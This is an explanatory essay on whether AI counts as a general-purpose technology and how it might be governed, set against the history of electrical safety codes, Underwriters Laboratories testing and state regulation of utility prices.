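# Governing general-purpose AI: control, safety and accountability as adoption spreads, compared with electricity and computing

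## What is a general-purpose technology, and which questions does it raise for governance?

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Economists adopted the term in the 1990s, when some of them wanted growth models that represented technology as more than a single number. They now disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) is a general-purpose technology.

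The label matters for governance because such a technology ends up in places its makers never planned for. Rules written for one machine in one trade then have to cover thousands of uses. Each such technology raises the questions of who controls it, how to make it safe, and who is accountable for the harm it does.

### The three tests

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the usual definition in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. A general-purpose technology should spread to most sectors, get better over time and so keep lowering costs for its users, and make it easier to invent new products and processes.

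Bresnahan and Trajtenberg studied how these properties reinforce one another. A better electric motor makes it worthwhile to design a washing machine, and washing machine sales make it worthwhile to design a better motor. But if motor makers wait for appliances and appliance makers wait for motors, the technology stalls, even though everyone would gain if they moved together.

In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) quantify each test for electricity and information technology in the United States. They date the start of the electricity era to 1894, when electricity reached one per cent of horsepower in the median manufacturing industry, and that of the information technology era to 1971, when computers and software reached one per cent of the capital stock in the median industry.

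Electricity spread more evenly than computers. Every branch of manufacturing adopted it at roughly the same time, and by 1929 nearly 70 per cent of American households had a connection. By 1975, computers and software made up more than 5 per cent of the capital in six of 62 sectors, while some sectors bought little of either before 1985.

Computers improved far more than electricity. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about ten times cheaper over the twentieth century, while computers, adjusted for quality, became about ten thousand times cheaper in the four decades after 1960. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the price per kilowatt-hour does not reflect improvements in motors and other electrical equipment.

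Invention is harder to measure. Patents per head in the United States rose between 1900 and 1930 and again after 1977, and the later rise was much stronger. A change in patent law can alter that count without any change in inventiveness, but trademarks, which patent law does not cover, followed a similar pattern.

Jovanovic and Rousseau concede that most technologies meet all three tests to some degree, so the category has no clear boundary. Some historians have concluded that the category is not very useful. The economic historian Alexander Field pointed out that the felt-tipped pen has many uses but changed very little, while the cotton gin had large effects despite having only one use.

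Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, answer Field with a longer list of characteristics. The most useful addition is that a general-purpose technology has no close substitutes. Televisions, telephone exchanges and electronic computers can run only on electricity, whereas a pencil can replace a felt-tipped pen.

Bekar and colleagues also note that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that nobody can name the year it became one. Early promise is not a reliable guide either. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics, but engineers never made them efficient enough for most of the economy to adopt. Legislators who wait for certainty will therefore act late, but if they act on early promise, they will sometimes regulate a technology that never becomes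 general-purpose.

### Does AI pass?

Whether AI is a general-purpose technology depends a good deal on which AI is meant, and when. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) argued at length that it was not one. They accepted that firms had found many uses for AI but denied that firms used it widely. In a US Census Bureau survey covering 2017, fewer than 3 per cent of firms were using or testing machine learning. In 2019, AI jobs made up at most 2.4 per cent of vacancies in any American sector.

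They also thought AI failed the criterion on substitutes, because if firms removed it, people or older software could take the work back, in many cases with more reliable results. They preferred to call AI a large technical system, a term scholars have applied to infrastructure such as telecommunications. Their reason was that progress in AI depends on algorithms, chips and data advancing together, while different industries place their own demands on each.

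Some of this is now badly out of date. The AI that Vannuccini and Prytkova examined was, by their own account, mostly software that did one task, such as recognising images or playing a game. Chatbots that could take on almost any written task reached the public in late 2022. Adoption has also changed. A newer Census Bureau survey put the share of American firms using AI at roughly 17 per cent in March 2026.

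*The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), where that figure appears, makes the main recent case that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, is a general-purpose technology. Generative AI most easily passes the test of improvement. A $349 graphics chip performed 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip performed 15.1 trillion in 2024, so a dollar bought nearly sixty times as much computing. On top of that, better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.

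Baily and colleagues' examples of knock-on inventions from AI are coding assistants, robots that take instructions from models trained on both text and images, and agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps) that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims. They add that AI speeds up research itself, which makes it an "invention in the method of invention". An older example is hybrid corn, which gave breeders a method for producing superior corn for each locality. Vannuccini and Prytkova made much the same point about AI in 2021, but the two sides disagree over whether it makes AI a general-purpose technology or something else.

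Other economists tentatively agree with Baily and colleagues. Calvino, Haerle and Liu, in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a paper for the OECD, find that generative AI appears to show all three characteristics. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, thinks it may rank with steam and electricity but expects the full effect to take time. Bresnahan, who helped write the original definition, is less convinced. He argues in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024) that the early commercial uses of AI are narrow and extremely profitable, and that the technology still needs new innovations before it can serve many sectors.

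On this evidence AI passes the improvement test outright and probably passes the invention test, but it is doubtful whether it passes the spread test. AI has many uses, but few users rely on it deeply, and the objection about substitutes has held up better than the adoption figures. Most firms that lost their AI tomorrow could presumably go back to people and older software, with some disruption. That would change if firms rebuilt their work around AI, but Baily and colleagues leave open whether they will. They note that the groundwork for modern computing was in place by the end of the 1940s, some fifty years before the surge in productivity.

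### Control, safety and accountability

Governance, in the broad sense, includes much more than statutes. Engineers write technical standards, and testing bodies certify products against them. Insurers decide which risks to cover and at what price. Courts decide who pays after an accident. Companies write terms of use for their customers and rules for their own staff. In a young industry, those rules often exist before any law does.

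Control concerns who may decide how people use a technology, and whether anyone can stop that use. A power company has control if it can disconnect a customer, and a government has control if it can order a product off the market. Safety means preventing harm through design, testing, inspection, training or limits on who may buy the technology. Accountability concerns who must explain harm after it happens, who must pay for it, and whom a court or regulator may punish.

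The people who control a technology can be different from those who are accountable for the harm it causes. A company may be able to switch off a service remotely but owe nothing to the people it harmed. An insurer may pay for a failure that it had no power to prevent.

Generality makes a technology harder to govern, as a comparison with a lift shows. A lift has one job, carrying people and goods between floors. An inspector can load the car beyond its rated weight and check that the brake holds and that the doors stay shut while the car is moving. A lift can fail in many ways, but its job defines what counts as failure, so the inspector knows when the list of tests is reasonably complete.

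An electricity supply comes with no such list. An engineer can check the voltage at the socket, but the danger depends largely on what people plug in, which may be a reading lamp, a hospital ventilator or a badly repaired heater. Similarly, people use the same language model, an AI model that produces text, to draft a letter, write software and ask about chest pain. A level of accuracy that is good enough for the letter may be dangerous for the chest pain, and a tester who has checked only the model's letters has learned little about the safety of its medical answers.

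Much safety law is modelled on products with a specific purpose, such as lifts. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It defines "performance" as the system's ability to achieve that purpose. These definitions suit a program that matches faces, which is one reason purpose-built AI was easier to test. When a company offers a chatbot as help with more or less anything, the intended purpose is so broad that it gives testers little to measure performance against.

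The other two properties of a general-purpose technology add to the difficulty. The technology keeps improving, so an inspector's verdict on last year's version may not hold for this year's. It also prompts invention elsewhere, so some of its most important uses do not exist when the maker puts the product on sale, and the maker could not have foreseen them then, however careful it was.

Economists disagree about whether AI is widely used or only has many uses, and the distinction matters for governance. AI already has many uses, which is enough to cause the testing problem regardless of the adoption figures. Control becomes an acute problem when a service is widely used and has no substitutes, because people who cannot do without it have little power to bargain with whoever runs it. On the evidence so far, AI fully raises the safety question but only partly raises the control question, which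 becomes more pressing as people rely on AI more.

### Models and systems, developers and deployers

It is usually clear which object a lift inspector should examine and which firm made it, but neither is obvious with AI. Two distinctions help.

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that developers adjust during training until the model can carry out a wide range of tasks. The AI Act defines such a model by what it can do and whether other firms can build it into their products, not by how many people use it. A model can therefore be "general-purpose" in law long before economists would call the technology general-purpose.

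A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model. In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission explains that a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For example, before ChatGPT's release in 2022, people reached OpenAI's models through programming code or a specialist website. ChatGPT added a conversation window, which let far more people use the models. According to the Commission, an AI agent is typically also a system, with at least one general-purpose model inside it, and the Act has no separate category for agents.

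An AI model is somewhat like an electricity supply, and the systems built on it are like appliances, since one model can serve many products. But a model's training shapes the behaviour of every product that contains it, whereas a lamp works the same way whichever power station supplies it. A fault in the model can therefore appear in thousands of products at once, under different brand names.

The second distinction is between the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which uses AI in its own work or service, as a bank does when it screens loan applications. Between them there is often a downstream provider, which builds a product on a model, usually one that another firm trained.

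The AI Act calls both model developers and system makers "providers" if they place the model or system on the market or put it into service under their own name. The Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as "deployers", so a person who asks a chatbot for advice at home has none of a deployer's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, but the wording for provider, deployer and general-purpose AI model is unchanged in Eduverse's copy of the consolidated Act.

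One company may fill several of these roles, as when a developer sells its own chatbot and its staff use it at work. More often, the roles fall to separate organisations. For example, a laboratory may train a model, a software firm may build a note-taking tool on it, and a hospital may buy the tool so that doctors can summarise their consultations. If a summary leaves out a drug allergy and a patient is harmed, all three had some control over the outcome. The laboratory could have trained the model differently, the software firm chose the model and decided how the tool would present its summaries, and the hospital decided whether a doctor had to check each one. Each could also have done some testing, but a court would still have to decide which of them, if any, is liable to the patient.

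## How was electricity made safe as it spread?

Americans had decades of experience with another dangerous source of power, the steam boiler, before electricity spread. Electricity went through the same stages, from accidents to insurers' inspections to a national code, in a third of the time. In the 1850s a boiler exploded somewhere in the country almost every four days, and in 1865 an explosion on the Mississippi steamer Sultana killed over 1,800 people. According to the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, most people saw such disasters as acts of God, but its founders disagreed. They set up the company in June 1866 to inspect boilers as well as insure them, and its standards soon became the usual specifications for building and maintaining boilers, according to its own *The history of HSB*. Boilers still exploded often. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) used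 the company's records to report 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. American mechanical engineers did not publish a national boiler code until 1914, and ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* describes how some manufacturers and railway managers resisted it.

### The wires over New York

The Brush Electric Company lit Broadway in 1880 with arc lights, which make light by driving a current between two carbon rods. Forty lamps on one circuit needed about 2,000 volts. Rival companies strung their wires overhead among the telegraph, telephone and burglar-alarm lines. A lighting wire that lost its insulation and touched a telegraph wire could make the telegraph wire deadly many blocks away.

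In 1884, five years before the deaths popularly said to have prompted the law, the state legislature ordered companies in cities of 500,000 or more to put every wire underground by November 1885. No company could meet the deadline, so an 1885 act appointed commissioners to plan shared conduits, and an 1887 act transferred their powers to a Board of Electrical Control that included the mayor. A private company built the conduits and charged rent for the space. Once a conduit was ready, the lighting and telegraph companies had 90 days to move in.

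Whenever New York City passed an ordinance to bury the wires, businessmen such as Jay Gould of Western Union won an injunction against it, according to a history site at the City University of New York. Western Union also argued that Congress had given telegraph companies the right to use post roads, including every street in the city. In April 1889, the federal Circuit Court for the Southern District of New York rejected most of that argument in *Western Union Tel. Co. v. Mayor of the City of New York*. It treated burial as an ordinary safety regulation and protected only the wires on the elevated railway until a higher court could decide.

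By then several people had died. On 9 October 1889 the Board told the lighting companies to stop using overhead wires until its expert had certified them. Two days later John Feeks, a Western Union lineman, touched a live wire above a lunchtime crowd, and his body hung burning in the tangle of wires. The mayor, Hugh Grant, ordered the city's workmen to take down badly insulated wires. On the night of 14 October the arc lights went out across much of Manhattan. *New York City's First Blackout* (Jonnes, 2004) calls this the country's first blackout. Grant had said that he would rather see every electric light in the city stop than be responsible for a death (NYC Municipal Archives, *The Electric Grid*).

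Two lighting companies then won an injunction that required the city to list each defective wire in writing and allow reasonable time for repairs before removing it. The city had not provided conduits for the companies or let them build their own, and they claimed it had also refused them permits to repair the old wires. On appeal, the New York Supreme Court held in *United States Illuminating Co. v. Grant* (1889) that none of this excused the companies. If the Board had wrongly refused permits, they could have sued for them. The judges held that the companies were responsible for inspecting their own equipment, and that an official could remove a deadly wire without notice because "human life is more sacred than the forms of legal procedure". They added that the city might be liable for the harm if it left such wires up.

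One judge, Barrett, noticed that the electric lighting companies had incorporated under an act of 1848, when probably nobody had dreamed of lighting streets this way. They had used a harmless general law to set up a dangerous business, which the law permitted because its drafters could not have imagined it.

The city then cut down miles of wire. In February 1890 a New Zealand newspaper (Papers Past) reported that the Brush company had discharged all its men and that New York was preparing to go back to gas, but the city did not stay with gas. In *Fearing electricity*, the historian Sullivan (1995) blames the panic on the city's failure to bury the wires and on the public quarrel over safety, and concludes that most New Yorkers, though frightened, could not give up electricity.

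### Edison's remedy

That quarrel was partly commercial. Thomas Edison's companies sold low-voltage direct current, which flows one way. George Westinghouse was the leading seller of alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. A transformer can raise the voltage of alternating current so that a thin wire can carry it a long way, then lower it at the customer's building. In 1887 the Edison Electric Light Company had already published a "Warning" that reprinted accounts of deaths from high-voltage alternating current.

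On the day of the blackout, the editor of the *North American Review* telegraphed Edison to ask for an article. According to Edison's letter to the magazine, the editor worried that if it missed the next issue, the public would have forgotten too much to give full weight even to Edison's word. *The Dangers of Electric Lighting*, which the website Tesla Universe reprints, appeared in November. Edison argued that no known insulation could hold high-voltage current for long, because vibration, air and gas wore it away. He said burying the wires would only move the deaths into manholes, shops and houses, because current would leak into telephone lines and low-voltage wires in the same conduit. He proposed a legal limit of 600 or 700 volts for direct current, which inspectors would enforce as they did the rules for boilers, and a ban on alternating current.

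The proposal would have suited Edison because it would have shut down his competitors at no cost to him, as his own New York network never went above 220 volts. He did disclose that his company had bought patents for an alternating-current system, and said that he had protested the purchase. He also explained that rivals used high voltage to save copper, since running forty lamps on four 500-volt circuits took two and a half times as much copper as running them on one 2,000-volt circuit.

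A ban on alternating current would have been a poorly targeted response to the accidents. Jonnes describes the arc lights as running on alternating current, but Edison's own article implies that most arc-light machines produced an unsteady kind of direct current. If he was right, many of the wires that frightened New Yorkers would have stayed up under the ban. Edison was closer to correct on two points: insulation did decay, as the appeal judges found, and regular inspection did become part of the answer. Westinghouse replied to him in the same magazine, according to *The Westinghouse Legacy*. At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, alternating current lit the grounds without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Engineers kept the high voltage but confined it to the street side of the transformer.

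### The insurers write the rules

Fire insurers had started work eight years before the panic, for a different reason, the risk of fire. In May 1881 Edison assured the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire" (letter quoted in O'Reilly's *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*). But one group of insurers found electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered, according to *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), a history by a former secretary of the committee that now writes the American wiring code.

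In October 1881 the New York Board adopted seven short rules, which Mike Holt Enterprises' *NEC* (1999) reprints in full. Wires had to have 50 per cent more conductivity than the lamps required. Arc lights needed glass globes to catch falling sparks. Owners had to fit a shut-off where electricity entered from outside. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply for permission with a count of the lamps, an electrician's certificate and a three-foot sample of the wire. The insurers had no police powers, but an owner who ignored the rules presumably put the building's fire insurance at risk. In January 1882 the Edison Electric Light Company complained in a bulletin that fires from arc lights had prejudiced insurers against all electric lamps, including its own. The national association of fire insurers took over the rules that year.

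Britain acted at nearly the same time and gave the state a larger role. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let the Board of Trade, a government department, make safety regulations as binding as the supplier's licence. Local authorities could add by-laws if the Board approved them. In the same year the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians published rules for preventing fires from electric lighting, which developed into today's British wiring regulations. Edison admired the British system because it put the responsibility in one place. Others in the American electrical industry were less impressed, and one complained in 1896 that the Board of Trade's London rules were so conservative that they stagnated the whole business.

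By 1896 the United States had five wiring codes that contradicted one another. Insurers and lighting companies had agreed on a joint code around 1890, but the president of their joint bureau never called it together again, and the insurers went on amending the rules alone. The National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules met in New York in March 1896. According to its minutes, C. H. Wilmerding, who spoke for the power stations, said that rule changes often forced them to throw out large stocks of material.

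The conference was careful about who could take part. An architect, Alfred Stone, asked whether companies that sold electrical goods should help write the rules for them. General Electric and Westinghouse sent men to the meeting, but the nine bodies behind the finished code were all associations of insurers, engineers, architects, fire chiefs, street railways or lighting companies. The committee sent its draft to 1,200 people in America and Europe, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* came out in 1897. All the associations had approved it by 1899.

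### Testing the products and inspecting the buildings

A wiring code is of little use if the switches are faulty. In 1894, William Henry Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected the Chicago fair for the insurers, set up a testing bureau above a fire station. It began with two employees and $350 of equipment, and later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) cite UL as a precedent for insuring AI agents and credit insurers with founding it. UL's authorised history, *The Engineer and the World's Fair* (2019), instead names Merrill as the founder, with money from fire insurers and some equipment manufacturers.

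To get a product listed, meaning certified as meeting a published safety standard, a manufacturer applied to UL, whose engineers said how many samples they needed. They tried to make the samples fail by exposing them to heat, flame, corrosion or whatever else the product might meet in use. In 1916 this took a month on average, and about half the products passed. A council of outside experts, many of them insurance men, reviewed the findings. From 1906 UL also sold labels for individual products, and its inspectors visited factories to check that the goods on the line matched the sample in the laboratory. Manufacturers used fifty million labels in 1915 and fifty million a month by 1923.

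In 1917 UL separated its finances from the insurers and relied on manufacturers' fees, which gave it a reason to be lenient with the firms whose products it tested. Its main safeguard was to charge the same fee whether a product passed or failed. It also barred council members who had a business interest in the result. These arrangements seem sensible, but most of the evidence that they worked comes from UL itself.

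UL's engineers could find only the hazards they looked for. The first product they tested was an asbestos paper, which they judged fireproof but useless as electrical insulation. The work of UL and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. It saved people there from fire, but doctors eventually established that breathing its dust killed many others.

Neither the listing nor the Code had legal force by itself. Cities and states gave them that force by adopting the Code, usually requiring a permit and an inspection before the power went on. In 1896 Pittsburgh was already enforcing the insurers' rules by ordinance, and Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires. William Brophy, who had long experience of inspection in Boston, told the conference that established contractors gave him no trouble, unlike men who charged less than proper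 work cost and then hid their work from the inspectors.

Every party had money at stake. Insurers paid for the fires. Lighting companies had seen New York's officials cut down their networks, and they wanted rules that would not change every year. Manufacturers might be unable to sell an unlisted switch in a city whose inspector asked for the label. City governments could owe damages, as the New York judges had warned. UL had little except its reputation, and in the years around the split, an officer of the insurers who had helped to start it was anxious to keep his association out of lawsuits over UL's verdicts on wire, hose and acetylene equipment.

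### Why it worked for a supply with unlimited uses

Nobody could list everything people would plug in, so engineers limited what the supply could do, whatever was attached to it, and tested each appliance separately.

The first limit was on voltage. The old arc-light circuits connected lamps in a single loop, so every extra lamp raised the total voltage by about 50 volts. Edison's network, and later the alternating-current ones, ran lamps side by side at a constant voltage, however many were on. An appliance maker could then design for one voltage, and a tester could check the insulation against it. The 1897 Code set separate rules for systems up to 300 volts, from 300 to 3,000, and above 3,000, and it kept transformers out of ordinary buildings unless an inspector gave special permission. Motors and electric heaters had to carry a plate showing the maker's name, the voltage and the current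 in amperes, so that an electrician could match the equipment to the circuit.

The second limit was on current. The heat that a current produces in a wire rises with the square of the current:

heat per second = current² × resistance

Doubling the current in a wire quadruples the heat, so an overloaded wire inside a wall can start a fire. A fuse is a strip of metal that melts and breaks the circuit when the current passes a set value. Under the Code, a fuse's rating could not exceed what its wire could safely carry, and a single fuse could normally protect lamps drawing no more than six amperes in total. At 110 volts that is 660 watts, or eleven 60-watt bulbs. If the householder added a heater, the fuse melted and the lights went out, even if the electrician who fitted the fuse had not foreseen heaters.

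Householders could defeat a fuse by jamming a coin into its holder. Even a working fuse might not prevent a fatal shock, because far less than one ampere through the chest can kill, too little to blow a six-ampere fuse. Protection from shock depended instead on insulation, enclosed fittings and listed appliances. The whole system covered only harm from the electricity itself, so an inspector checking a factory's wiring had no reason to ask what the factory made.

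The last part of making electricity safe was dividing responsibility between the supplier and the customer. The insurers' 1881 shut-off was already located where the wires entered the building, and the 1897 Code required both a switch and a fuse or circuit breaker there, able to cut off the entire current. The meter, which is used for billing, is usually near the same spot and became the customary boundary. The supplier is responsible for the wires up to about that point and the building's owner for the wiring beyond it, although the exact boundary varies with local rules. After a fire, an investigator can often tell which side of the boundary it started on. This division is possible because the supplier delivers the same thing to everyone and has no say in how customers use it.

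### Fires and deaths

It is hard to say how many lives these measures saved, because the early figures do not allow a comparison of deaths with the amount of electricity in use before and after each rule. Edison wrote in 1889 of a record of nearly a hundred deaths, but he was campaigning at the time and conceded that most of the victims worked for electric or telegraph companies.

Home electrical fires in the United States were 31 per cent lower in 2015–2019 than in 1980–1984, according to National Fire Protection Association estimates reported in Electrical News' *U.S. Sees Significant Drop in Home Electrical Fires*. Injuries fell by 18 per cent and deaths by only 9 per cent, so deaths per fire rose by about a third. Fires peaked at about 75,000 in 1980, so starting the comparison there makes the fall look larger. But the population also grew by about two-fifths over the period, so fires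 per person fell by about half. The association attributes part of the improvement to smoke alarms and smart-home technology, but wiring rules tightened over the same period, and these totals are not enough to separate their effects.

When a wire is damaged, current can jump the gap and burn hot enough to light a wall, often without drawing enough current to trip an ordinary breaker. An arc-fault breaker detects the irregular pattern and cuts the power. *New Technology for Preventing Residential Electrical Fires*, by Lee, Trotta and King of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, put fires from home wiring at over 40,000 a year when the device was new. According to the standards body ANSI, the 1999 Code required the breakers for bedroom circuits from January 2002. The Commission estimated that their proper use could prevent half of electrical fires, a figure that ESFI, an electrical-safety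 charity, still repeats. That figure is a projection that assumes people have the breakers, not a measured fall in fires.

The main objection to arc-fault breakers concerns which houses have them. The CPSC's own 1987 study, which its staff later cited in support of the device, found that wiring fires happened mostly in homes over 20 years old, with the highest rates in those over 40. NAHB (2017), the home builders' association, uses the same pattern to argue that the requirement falls on the wrong houses, because a new code mainly governs new wiring. Builders pay for the breakers, so they have an interest in making this argument, but their point about age is sound. It also means that any benefit will arrive decades late, as the houses wired since 2002 grow old. Most places that adopt the Code keep the arc-fault rules as written, according to IBHS, a research institute funded by insurers,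 though opponents in some states have tried to have them removed.

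## Who controlled electricity once everyone depended on it?

The wiring codes dealt with fire and shock. Insurers had no reason to care what a company charged for electricity or whether it would run a line to a poor street. In the 1880s and 1890s, American city councils handled rates and service, mostly by contract.

### Rival companies in the same streets

A company that wanted to sell electricity needed the city's permission, called a franchise, to run wires through the streets. *Regime Change and Corruption* (Troesken 2006) describes franchises as contracts, typically for twenty to fifty years, that set a maximum price and a minimum level of service. The city could not change the terms by itself. The maximum prices soon had little effect, because production costs and the general price level were falling. In Cleveland, a gas company whose 1867 franchise allowed it to charge $3 per thousand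 cubic feet was charging $2 by the early 1870s.

Cities also encouraged competition by granting several franchises. Direct current could travel only about a mile from the generator, so a large city had room for many small power stations. About 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity in Chicago in 1907, according to Bradley's *The Origins of Political Electricity* (1996). Bradley, a free-market advocate, thinks open competition served customers well. The average American price fell from 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 2.89 cents in 1907 and 1.97 cents in 1917. But 33 states had regulatory commissions by 1915, so competition can explain only the early part of that fall, and better generators would have lowered costs under any system.

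Competition was brief in most places. Troesken's clearest example comes from gas, which had similar economics to electricity. Rival companies on Chicago's west side drove the price down from $2.25 to $1.00 in the late 1880s, but within a few years all the city's gas companies had merged, and prices rose by 25 per cent. Baltimore, Cleveland and New York went through the same cycle.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. Electricity seemed to fit because a second set of wires in the same street adds a great deal of cost but few new customers. Large stations also cost less to run per unit of electricity, and alternating current let one of them serve several towns. Lyon and Wilson (2012), in *Capture or contract?*, calculate that by 1917 an efficient station produced enough for about a third of the average state's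 population. A company large enough to serve both homes and factories could also keep its generators busy for longer, because homes used most electricity in the early evening and factories used it during the day.

### The bargain of 1907

In June 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company, proposed a bargain to the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body. Each company would get the exclusive right to serve its territory, and in return a public body would set its prices at "cost, plus a reasonable profit". Insull argued that competition frightened investors into charging companies more to borrow, and that customers ultimately paid for this.

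Most of Insull's fellow executives disliked the idea because they saw regulation as a threat. Bradley argues that they changed their minds because they faced a worse threat from cities. Many cities were considering buying or building their own power systems, and from about 1900 a number of states let cities set prices without a company's consent once its franchise had expired. In 1907 a committee of the association, headed by Insull, warned that private companies would not survive unless regulation replaced competition. The National Civic Federation, whose members came from business, labour and universities, recommended regulated monopoly the same year.

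New York and Wisconsin acted within months. New York turned its gas and electricity commission, set up in 1905, into a Public Service Commission with full powers. Massachusetts had regulated electricity since 1887, but its commission had limited powers.

Public anger did much to bring about state regulation of utilities in Wisconsin. Ranney's *Taming the jungle of public utilities* traces much of that anger to the Milwaukee Electric Railway & Light Company, which raised its streetcar fares in 1894 and two years later had such a bitter wage dispute with its workers that most of the city boycotted it. Utility executives eventually supported state regulation because they thought the cities might treat them worse. The economist John Commons, who had worked with Insull on the Civic Federation's report, drafted the law.

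The law of 1907 allowed only "reasonable" prices and let existing companies stay outside it, since the legislature feared a constitutional challenge. Almost all of them joined, and each received a certificate that in most cases gave it a local monopoly. The state's supreme court upheld the law in 1911, and other states copied its wording. Ten new commissions followed in 1913 alone, including the District of Columbia's, and there were forty by 1934.

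The bargain also gave the company a duty to serve, which meant meeting all demand at the set price, according to the Cato Institute's account of the Wisconsin approach. An ordinary shopkeeper can turn a customer away, and the customer can go to another shop. Under the bargain, neither the company nor its customers had that freedom, so the customers' protection depended on how well the commission did its work.

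### What a company may charge

American commissions still set prices in much the same way. The formula in NARUC's *Ratemaking Fundamentals and Principles*, a guide from the national association of state regulators, comes to this:

permitted revenue = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (rate of return × capital invested)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the cost of a power line or a generator over the years it is in use. The capital invested, which regulators call the rate base, is what the company originally paid for its equipment, less the depreciation it has charged. The rate of return covers the interest on the company's debts and leaves a profit for its shareholders.

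*Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025) uses the example of a company with $10 billion of capital and a commission that allows a return of 8 per cent. That return is $800 million a year. If operating costs are $1.5 billion, depreciation $400 million and taxes $300 million, the company may collect $3 billion. If the commission expects it to sell 20 billion kilowatt-hours, the average price is 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

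The commission authorises the return but does not guarantee it. If a mild winter cuts sales by 5 per cent, the company collects $150 million less. If its costs stay the same, its return falls to $650 million, or 6.5 per cent. The company can then ask for a new rate case, the hearing at which the commission sets prices.

The formula can reward a company for building too much. If investors require a 7 per cent return and the commission allows 8, every extra $1 billion of equipment brings in $80 million a year and costs $70 million to finance. Shareholders gain $10 million a year even if customers hardly needed the equipment, and customers pay the $80 million plus depreciation. But a company that finds a way to save $100 million in operating costs has to pass on the saving at the next rate case. Two economists, Averch and Johnson, described this problem in 1962. The incentive to overbuild disappears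 if the allowed return equals what investors require, but nobody can observe that figure directly, and the company and its customers both hire experts to argue about it. Commissions can also refuse to let a company charge customers for equipment that was imprudent or that nobody uses.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis looked for the effect in four decades of American rate cases for electricity and gas. They used a standard model of share returns to estimate what shareholders would have required, and found that commissions had allowed one to five percentage points more over the past three decades. Utilities held 3 to 4 per cent more capital for each extra percentage point of return allowed on shareholders' money. They estimated the cost to customers at about $7 billion a year, with a range of $3 billion to $11 billion.

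But most of that money comes from overpaying for capital the companies would have owned anyway. Overbuilding adds fairly little, and Dunkle Werner and Jarvis say that earlier evidence for it was weak. Companies also chose when to ask for a rate case, asking sooner when their allowed return had become too low and waiting longer when it was generous. As a result, prices rose faster when the cost of capital went up than they fell when it went down.

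### Did the commissions protect customers?

On the traditional view, states created commissions to protect customers from a natural monopoly. Others think the companies wanted commissions as protection from city politics. A more sympathetic version of this second view is that state commissions protected honest investment, and customers gained because companies could build more. A power station has no other use, so once a company had built one, a city could set the price just high enough to cover fuel and wages. The company would keep running while its investors lost their money. A company that expected this would not build. City officials could also demand bribes by threatening to let in a competitor.

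In 1905 the state gave Chicago's city council power over gas prices. Gas had cost $1.00 per thousand cubic feet since 1897, and in 1906 the price fell to 85 cents. In *The Institutional Antecedents of State Utility Regulation*, Troesken (1994) concludes that the gas companies then lobbied for the state commission, which was created in 1913, to escape the council. He suggests that voters watched city officials more closely than state ones.

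It is much harder to show whether regulation made customers better off. George Stigler and Claire Friedland made the first serious attempt in 1962. About a third of the states still had no commission in the early 1920s, so they compared electricity prices in states with and without one, adjusting for income, urban population, the price of fuel and the share of cheap hydroelectric power. The difference was under 5 per cent and statistically weak, which surprised economists who had assumed that regulation kept prices down.

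Part of the result was a mistake. Sam Peltzman explains in a 1993 Chicago Booth Review essay that Stigler and Friedland had entered the regulation variable incorrectly and used the wrong kind of logarithm. When Peltzman corrected both errors using the original data, regulation appeared to lower prices by about a quarter and raise output by over half, but the corrected estimate was still too imprecise to rule out chance.

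Even a precise comparison from the 1920s could make commissions appear responsible for low prices that competition had produced. Jarrell (1978), in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, found that the states with competitive power markets were the first to regulate. Lyon and Wilson report that these states already had lower prices, and that their prices then fell more slowly than elsewhere. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, instead followed prices over time and also concluded that regulators respond more to the companies' concerns.

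Neufeld (2008) disagrees. He studied when each state adopted regulation and found that the timing fitted a desire to protect investment from corruption better than a scramble for monopoly profits. Lyon and Wilson saw that this could be tested by looking at what companies built. If commissions reassured investors, companies should have built more generators. If companies had captured the commissions, they should have raised prices, sold less and built fewer.

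Using census figures for each state from 1902 to 1937, they found that companies built less in states with a commission. Private generating capacity typically grew by 117 per cent every five years in states without one, and they estimate that a commission cut this growth by 51 percentage points. Their model implies that by 1937 the average regulated state would have had 75 per cent more capacity without a commission, but that projection compounds an uncertain estimate over many years. The estimated effect was close to zero in their simplest comparison and became large only after they allowed for lasting differences between states.

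The same kind of regulation can lead a company to build too much or too little. Lyon and Wilson point out that a generous return lets a monopolist charge higher prices, so customers buy less and the company needs fewer generators. Customers today may be less able to cut back.

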